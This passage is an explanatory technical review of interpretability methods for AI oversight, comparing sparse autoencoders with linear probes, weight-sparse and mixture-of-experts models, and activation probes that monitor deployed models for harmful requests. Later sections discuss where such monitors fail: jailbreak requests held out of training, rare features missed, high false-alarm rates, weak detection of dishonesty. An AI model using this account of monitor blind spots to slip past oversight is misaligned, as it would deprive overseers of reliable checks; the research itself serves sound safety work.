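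Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training, probably widens the gap. If a network gives each of 10,000 words a full-length direction and uses a ReLU to remove the interference, its squared weights must add up to about 10,000. A code that uses only the main patterns of correlation in 800 dimensions needs a total of 800. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay pushed networks towards this second kind of code, which works well for words that occur together predictably. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, strong weight decay made networks represent only the most frequent features.

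This supports the prediction that training favours the properties a task uses at the expense of others, but the evidence that other properties suffer comes mainly from small networks. The published matrices show that leverage is uneven, but not which features have too little. A signal that matters to an overseer could be rare and have low leverage. It could also share a direction with common features and be easy to detect in familiar settings. A probe for it would then look reliable in testing but could fail when the signal appeared without its usual context.

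## Does a sparse expansion added after training make features readable?

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find features that nobody thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do. Trained autoencoders provide useful lists of candidate features. But a plain probe on the original activations usually detects an already named feature at least as well. Much of the evidence that latents match a model's own features is also weaker than it looks.

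### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each latent i has a list of d weights eᵢ and an offset bᵢ. The encoder multiplies the model's activations h by these weights and adds the offset. The simplest design then applies a ReLU:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ).

The decoder gives each latent a direction uᵢ of length 1 and adds up the directions of the active latents, plus a fixed offset c:

ĥ = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + c.

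Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the other term penalises activity, which keeps most latents at zero.

The penalty on activity also lowers the values of the latents that stay active. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1, and a latent with exactly the right direction has activation z. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

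Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes values above it unchanged. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of latents, and the smallest group must reconstruct the activations as well as it can without the other latents.

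| Step | Sparse autoencoder | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Learned, and each latent reads all d activations | Largely random, and each Kenyon cell reads about seven channels |
| Keeping most units off | Activity penalty, learned threshold or top-k rule | Firing threshold and inhibition from APL |
| Output | A weighted sum that rebuilds all d activations | Weighted sums that promote approach or avoidance |
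| What drives learning | Errors in rebuilding the activations | Rewards and punishments |

The top-k rule has much the same effect as the fly's shared inhibition. Suppose five cells receive drives of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. Subtracting 6.5 from each drive silences all but the top two cells, which are the same two that a top-k rule with k = 2 would keep.

APL sets its inhibition by feedback, so the number of active cells can vary. If the inhibition equals the cells' total output, it settles at 5.5 in this example, and three cells stay active with outputs of 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Doubling every drive doubles the outputs but keeps the same three cells active. With drives of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7, the inhibition settles at 6.5 and all five cells stay active. The number of active units can also vary between inputs under BatchTopK, unlike under a strict top-k rule.

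Sparse autoencoders are usually much sparser than the fly's olfactory code. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used one with about half a million latents, 64 of them active at a time, to read activations in OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is a coding level of about 0.01%, compared with 5% to 10% in the fly. Very sparse random expansions amplify noise badly, so an autoencoder needs to learn good input weights.

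### How one feature ends up in several latents

Suppose a model represents "mentions an animal" with a unit vector a, and "the animal is a dog" with a unit vector g at right angles to a. A text about a dog then gives the activation h = a + g. An autoencoder could use one latent for each feature, both with a value of 1, for an activity penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single latent with the direction (a + g)/√2 and a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct h exactly, so training favours the single latent, which has the smaller penalty.

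The "animal" latent must then stay off for dogs, which it can do with the input weights a − g. These give 1 for an animal in general and 0 for a dog. Researchers call this absorption, because the "dog" latent has absorbed part of the "animal" feature. Used as a detector, the "animal" latent would work well on most animals but miss dogs.

Feature splitting takes this further. An autoencoder with enough latents can have one latent each for dogs, cats and horses, and none for animals in general. Shi and colleagues note that it can do this and still score well on standard evaluations. A linear probe with weights a avoids both problems because it outputs 1 for every animal.

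Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent with this kind of gap in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google language model. The latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random example with the feature higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The autoencoder may have split one concept by language, or the model itself may represent the phrase partly by its wording.

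### Whether good reconstruction means the right features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each input by adding up about 20 of them at different strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, the same numbers as in the data.

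The table shows the share of features that each design recovered, meaning that some latent's direction closely matched the feature's.

| Design | All features equally common | Features ranging from common to very rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7% to 9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7% to 9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

When some features occurred more often than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, even though one found 43% of the features and others found less than 10%.

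A rough calculation shows how an autoencoder can rebuild inputs without the right directions. In 100 dimensions, the best match for an input among 3,200 random directions typically explains about 12% of its squared length. Choosing another direction to match the remainder explains about 12% of that. After 20 such steps, the random directions would account for roughly 90% of the input. An autoencoder does worse because it chooses all its latents in one step, but it still has many ways to reconstruct inputs well.

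Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were common. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features are each active on more than about 3% of inputs, and together they account for more than half of all feature activity. Learning them reduces the loss far more than learning thousands of rare features. If TopK also recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the 43% it recovered would include features active on as few as about one input in 1,100.

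This test was very hard because 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions, which gives the interference on a simple probe a standard deviation of about 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would give about 400 false alarms per input, even if the probes used the true directions. Language models have much wider layers, so poor recovery here doesn't imply equally poor recovery there. But TopK's result with equally common features shows that an autoencoder could learn the directions from this data, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs failed.

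TopK also did best on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a more realistic set of artificial data whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on it, the average overlap between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs. The other designs still explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

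### What happens when parts of the autoencoder stay random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that had to keep some of their random starting weights. If a measure really detects learned features, the trained versions should do much better. They used three measures besides reconstruction:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from examples that strongly activate it. Another then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
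- For sparse probing, the researchers pick the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts.
- For causal editing, they change the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving others alone.

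The best partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. No single version achieved all three scores. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
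|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The version with a random encoder is the closest to the fly. Training changes its latents' thresholds and the decoder, but not the directions the latents respond to. The encoder expands 2,304 dimensions into 73,728 latents, a ratio of 32, which is close to the fly's 40. Unlike a Kenyon cell, though, each latent receives every input, and only 0.2% of the latents are active at once.

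This version did clearly worse than the trained one, but much better than chance. It scored 0.64 in sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, so it kept about 62% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance. In a later layer of the same model, it scored 0.72 and the trained autoencoder 0.81, and in Llama-3-8B the scores were 0.71 and 0.77, so it kept 73% and 80% of the advantage. The difference was larger for interpretability. Only about 30% of the random encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Learned input weights seem to matter most for producing latents that people can describe.

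Random latents can do fairly well at probing because there are so many to choose from. The best of 73,728 random directions has an overlap of about 0.09 with any given concept's direction, more than four times the typical size. If texts with and without the concept differ by eight standard deviations along its direction, and the other variation is equal in all directions, the best random latent separates the two groups by about 0.7 standard deviations. That is enough to classify 64% of texts correctly before any threshold is applied. These tests also make poor use of a random expansion because they read at most five latents, whereas the fly's output neurons add up the activity of many Kenyon cells.

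The other two versions are less random than they sound. The version with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and both probing and interpretability depend on when latents are active. In the version kept near its random start, each decoder direction must have an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows an overlap of 0.6 with almost any feature, about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions in this layer. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constrained directions have practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary feature, but an overlap of 0.6 could be enough for a latent to be useful.

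The baseline for causal editing is about 0.5, because the score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others, and an edit that changes nothing preserves almost all of them. One failed version of the autoencoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one. Similar scores for random and learned latents in that model are therefore almost no evidence that the two are equally good. The test is more informative in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained autoencoder reached 0.72.

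Across all models and layers, full training gave significantly better results in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. So training improves these scores, but a high score alone is weak evidence that latents match a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment of the method, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design also report scores for partly random versions of it.

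They also conclude that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models, because its partly random versions also scored close to the trained one on real models. That doesn't follow if, as they argue, the scores don't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features. TopK might still find more of a real model's features than the other designs do.

### Latents against plain probes

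An autoencoder's latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activations they come from. They could still help a probe if they made the concept easier to learn from a few examples, or if they kept the probe from relying on irrelevant patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They fitted probes to the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including plain logistic regression, which fits a linear probe. To imitate a practitioner, they picked the best method for each question on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, adding the latent probes to the available methods slightly lowered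 average test performance. The latent probes were picked for 14 of the 113 questions.

The latents also gave no meaningful average advantage when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the latent probes. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved the latent probes only a little, so much of the problem was probably that relevant latents, like the one for "living room", did not work on the new texts.

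In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same weakness in a task closer to oversight, detecting harmful user requests. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the team kept certain jailbreaks for the final test. A plain linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 even on the unfamiliar requests. Fitting the training data well took probes on about 20 latents, since no single latent was enough. These probes also worked on new requests of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones.

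This is partly because the autoencoder loses relevant information. When the team fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the loss. Further training on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar requests to 0.039.

Probes on latents sometimes do better than probes on raw activations when they have to combine evidence from a whole text. Tillman and Mossing took each latent's highest value across all the tokens and fitted a probe to the 1,000 most relevant latents. With enough training data, this probe beat one on the last token's raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers in GPT-4o. It didn't do better on the sentiment of film reviews, probably because the last token already summarises it.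 In two of four tests on text unlike the training data, such as non-English text after training on English, the latent probes did worse than raw-activation probes that were about as accurate on familiar text.

The advantage came from combining tokens along the autoencoder's directions, since taking the highest values before switching off the weaker latents worked equally well. A better plain probe can recover much of this advantage. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, taking the highest value across tokens raised the latents' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% when the competing methods included a linear probe that learns which tokens to weight most. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report repeatedly finding that an apparent advantage for latents disappeared against a strong enough baseline.

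The difference also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for that task. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed to generalise to combinations of features withheld from training.

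These results fit the earlier prediction that an expansion helps little when a concept already has a clear direction. Harmful intent evidently had a clear direction in Gemma, so an expansion could add almost nothing. None of these comparisons isolates the questions for which the fly's expansion would be most useful, such as whether exactly one of two features is active.

### What defenders of the method reply

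In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders find the right features. Even a classifier built on a perfect set of latents might not beat a linear probe, because a concept such as harmful intent might depend on many features. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and found that they don't.

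A member of the DeepMind team replied in the same exchange that the size of the gap still counts against autoencoders. If a linear probe finds a good direction for an important concept and the latents don't capture it well, either the model lacks that concept or the autoencoder has missed it. Failures on other tasks had also influenced the team's decision to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

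Artificial data can help separate these explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents also make poor probes on their benchmark, where every feature has a direction by construction, so the autoencoder must cause at least part of the problem there. Testing Marks's point directly would require a perfect autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes one as a control, built from the true directions and activations of 4,096 artificial features, along with control autoencoders that have random weights.

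Another commenter argued that a latent might capture the model's own concept, which could differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. A probe trained on human labels would then match those labels better, while the latent might better predict what the model does next. This is a good reason to test latents on the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request, but it doesn't make them good detectors of what people mean by harm.

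Marks also thinks latents could help when nobody can collect data that isolates a problem. For example, a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies might rely on gender. Someone could inspect the latents, decide which ones represent gender and remove them, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully, although simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. A harder case is distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what the user wants to hear, when the two agree in all the available data. A probe fitted to that data couldn't tell them apart, but separate latents might.

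### What the expansion is good for

In *Position*, a defence of sparse autoencoders, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know the concept. Autoencoders have done better when the task is to discover the concept. For example, given thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each received, a researcher can look for latents that predict clicks and then read their descriptions. In one study they cite, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, including asking a language model for ideas. In another, researchers found through latents that human ratings used to train chatbots often favoured toxic responses.

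In a third example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. The latents came from a closely related method. A linear probe could also have detected "rabbit", but only if someone had thought to look for it.

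The same ability helps researchers find mistakes in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only their harmless examples included questions. They corrected the data before fitting any probes, so the plain probe's near-perfect score partly reflects the autoencoder's help. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws, including a dataset in which AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Latents are convenient for this, but they could also find the flaws by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe gave its highest scores.

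An imperfect latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If the "animal" latent misses dogs, a monitor that relies on it will miss them every time. But a researcher who uses the latent only to get the idea of "animals" can label new examples, including dogs, and fit a plain probe to them. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that once the concept has a name, researchers no longer need the latent's activations, because they can check the hypothesis directly against the data.

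This doesn't help with features missing from the list, as most of the rare features in the artificial data were. Real autoencoders train on far more data and may learn much rarer features, but training still favors the common ones. The vocabulary could therefore lack a feature for a model's response to an unusual situation because that situation was too rare in the autoencoder's training text.

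## Does training a network to be sparse make it easier to read?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate features that overlap in a trained network. They can also make the network itself sparse during training, so that fewer features need separating afterwards. This seems to make individual units and connections easier for people to interpret. There is much less evidence that it helps a linear probe, which can already combine many units that each respond to several features.

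A network can be sparse in its weights or in its activations. Its weights are sparse if most possible connections are missing, as in the fly, where a Kenyon cell connects to about seven of 50 channels. Its activations are sparse if few units respond to any one input, as in the fly again, where 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a smell. Either can occur without the other. In the locust, for example, Kenyon cells are densely connected but respond sparsely.

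### How OpenAI trained networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, so their results don't fully separate the effects of sparse weights from those of sparse activations.

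The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could do it without the rest of the network. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activity, so that it carried no information about the input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

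When sparse and dense models had about the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as the dense models' circuits. Freezing only the circuit's units, while leaving everything else working, made the model much worse at the task. The circuits were sufficient for these tasks, and this result shows they were also necessary for doing them well.

The factor of 16 depends partly on how the team counted, because they removed whole units, not individual connections. If 20 units each take input from 20 others, a dense circuit has 400 connections, while one with 90% of its weights at zero has 40, even though both have the same number of units. Many of the dense circuit's connections might be too weak to matter, but someone trying to understand the circuit would have to check them.

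One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the network in total, so a person could plausibly find it without knowing the task in advance.

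The team used another circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. To work out whether a list is inside another list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten tokens. The team therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because it concerns the full model's behaviour on new inputs.

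The team chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because those circuits looked simple, and other circuits were messier. Freezing units at their average is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test would give the supposedly irrelevant units values from other inputs, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass it. Drori, who trained similar models, raises the same concern in the title of a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

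Removing more weights also made activations sparser, with activity in the residual stream increasingly concentrated in a few large values. Limiting activations directly improved interpretability too, but past a certain point the models lost too much ability to justify the gain.

### The cost, and ways to use existing models

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off. If the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, its predictions improve and its circuits get smaller.

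The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Modern AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and lose most of that speed when zeros are scattered among them. The team doesn't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

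They therefore tried to connect sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training adjusts the bridges and the sparse model so that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the final predictions.

In one test, the team gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quotation-mark unit to its value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a unit for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results from four-layer models suggest that a sparse model could help people read a dense one that needs much less compute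 to run.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, instead of training a separate sparse model. Each unit between the two matrices connects a few inputs to a few outputs. The resulting circuits had fewer connections than equally accurate circuits from methods that train a replacement for part of the network, and the decomposition needed less than 1% as much data. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but the new units may not correspond to features people can name.

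### Can people interpret single weights?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested, without choosing a task first, whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules for what those places had in common, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

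They tested each rule by restoring the weight first only where the rule applied, then only where it did not, and measuring how much of the damage each step repaired. A rule passed if the first step repaired at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because restoring the weight almost everywhere would repair nearly all the damage without explaining anything. For the "import or from" rule, the first step repaired 100% of the damage and the second 0%.

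The table shows the share of nonzero weights that had a passing rule. To pass the strictest test, a rule had to work reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new sample | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
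| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same children's stories. The sparse one had about six times the share of interpretable weights. The four models also ranked in the same order when different language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 percentage points.

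Part of the difference may arise because each weight matters less in a dense model. If 98% of a model's weights are zero, its computation depends entirely on the remaining 2%. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test, but the dense models had hardly any weights that influential. Any rule about a weight is hard to test when removing that weight barely changes the loss. The result still shows that studying single weights is a poor way to explain dense models, but a group of dense weights might have a clear function that this test would miss.

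The rules are also simple. Most depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, and they describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes. But they can be more detailed than a description of a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers in general. It has nine nonzero input weights, close to a Kenyon cell's seven inputs, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

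### What happens when few units are active

The five-layer models in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) match the fly's expansion most closely. The main model's MLP layers expand 256 numbers into 8,192 neurons, a ratio of 32, and keep only the eight most active. That is about 0.1% of the neurons, a far smaller fraction than in the fly. All the weights can be nonzero, so only the activations are sparse.

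Each neuron's score measures how well a short description predicts its activity, as in the earlier tests of autoencoder latents, and guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Neurons per MLP layer | Limit on active neurons | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.61 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.67 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.87 |

Widening the layer 32-fold raised the score by 0.10, and limiting activity raised it by another 0.20. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text about as well as the dense model with 1,024 neurons. A formula fitted to all 35 models suggests that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. But in the widest models with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons almost never fired.

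The team also showed how crowding makes neurons harder to interpret by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Most of the activity linked to each sparse neuron fell on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs that follow "they" and expressions of time. A linear probe might still separate these features by combining several neurons, but nobody could identify them from that neuron alone.

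Chess provides a test with known features, because the moves determine where every piece is. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained language models on written chess games and looked for the single unit that best detected each property of the board. Wider layers had better detectors, and limiting activity usually helped, but the sparsest setting was not always best.

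Limiting activity in the residual stream has a greater downside. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations after every layer except the last two. This left 3% to 6% of activations, close to the fly's coding level. Individual units responded to a narrower range of tokens than units in ordinary models, though this is partly a direct result of the limit.

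The accuracy of Takahashi and colleagues' largest sparse model fell from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%, and from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They describe the model's accuracy as competitive, but both sparse scores are close to guessing. Sparse MLP layers may reduce accuracy less because the residual stream can still carry dense information past them.

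### What mixture-of-experts models add

Many large language models have a form of sparse activation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but most neurons within a chosen expert can still be active.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared experts with ordinary MLP layers across 12 released models. It fitted linear probes on one to 64 neurons for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of computer code. Single-neuron probes did much better in the mixture-of-experts models, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. One such model with about a billion active parameters did better than a dense model from the same family with seven times as many.

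The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. A neuron that responds to both brackets and Spanish verbs looks like a pure bracket detector if its expert never receives Spanish. That may be harmless, since the model never uses the neuron on Spanish text, but the router has already removed examples that the probe would otherwise have to distinguish from brackets. Herbst and colleagues also searched every expert in every layer for the best result, which gave them more chances to find a good neuron. A monitor that relied on one expert would miss the same concept in any token that the router sent elsewhere.

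Whole experts are less clearly specialised. Herbst and colleagues gave most of the experts they studied a short label that predicted where the expert was active, such as closing brackets in mathematical text. But in *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted the latents for all the experts by meaning into about 50 groups. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an average expert's 20 latents fell into 11.3 groups. The latents of an expert with a single speciality would all fall into one group, and random sorting would spread them across about 16.6.

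The two findings may be compatible, because Herbst and colleagues based their labels on the 20 passages where an expert had the largest effect. A label can fit those passages and leave out much of what the expert does elsewhere. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated features can share an expert, just as they can share a dimension, because they rarely occur together.

Other evidence counts against the idea that experts are neatly separated. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that in six models, the directions associated with different experts differed about as much as those within a single expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless training explicitly encourages it.

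Toy models suggest that networks that mix features less can also represent fewer of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct known features. Among networks with the same total number of parameters, those with more experts had less superposition, but the dense network represented more features and had lower error.

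### Whether a linear probe benefits, and at what scale

These experiments mostly test whether single units match concepts that people can name. The fly doesn't need such a match because its output neurons add up input from many Kenyon cells. None of the experiments directly tests the prediction that a sparse expansion makes it easier for a linear readout to compute arbitrary functions of the features, such as whether exactly one of two features is active.

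The probes used by Herbst and colleagues come closest. The advantage of the mixture-of-experts models was largest when the probes used one neuron and shrank as they used more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from concentrating a concept in fewer neurons rather than from allowing a linear reader to extract more. That could still help an overseer who has few labelled examples or doesn't yet know what to look for.

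In the chess models, sparse activity helped more when units were read together than when they were read singly. Replacing the experts' usual activation function with a ReLU cut the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166. The score for the best single unit per board property hardly changed, going from 0.424 to 0.418, but the score for reconstructing the board from the units rose from 0.73 to 0.83. This fits the fly's use of many cells better than the single-neuron results do, although the board properties are natural features of chess rather than arbitrary questions.

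The clearest improvements come from models much smaller than those people use. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the five-layer models learned only from children's stories. Herbst and colleagues studied released models with up to tens of billions of parameters, but lacked the computing resources to include the largest ones. The models they compared also differ in more than their routing, so the comparison is weaker evidence for an effect of sparsity than a controlled experiment would be.

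Sparse decomposition has reached a similar size, but only for part of a model. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in the smallest GPT-2. The errors from those 48 replacements added up, so they had to retrain the remaining nonzero values.

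## How far can feature readouts be relied on for oversight?

Companies already use probes to monitor deployed language models, mainly for requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. This monitoring is harder than most of the tests described so far because harmful requests are rare, false alarms disrupt honest users, and attackers don't phrase their requests like the training examples. Probes take little compute and are accurate enough to serve as a first filter, but usually not accurate enough to act on alone. The evidence that probes can detect dishonesty is much weaker.

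### Why rare events leave little room for false alarms

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so there are about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Catching every harmful request would barely change this ratio. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

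Studies often report a probe's AUC, but a probe with a high AUC can still perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. The table shows the share of harmful requests a probe catches if the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 16% |
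| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 54% |

On the same assumption, the probe in the example would need an AUC of about 0.99994.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, ran several monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. One monitor flagged none of them, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%. If 1 session in 100,000 were harmful, a rate that high would produce about 120 false alarms for each harmful session.

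### How much accuracy survives a change of setting

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the team removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical dialogues and conversations in which a model uses tools.

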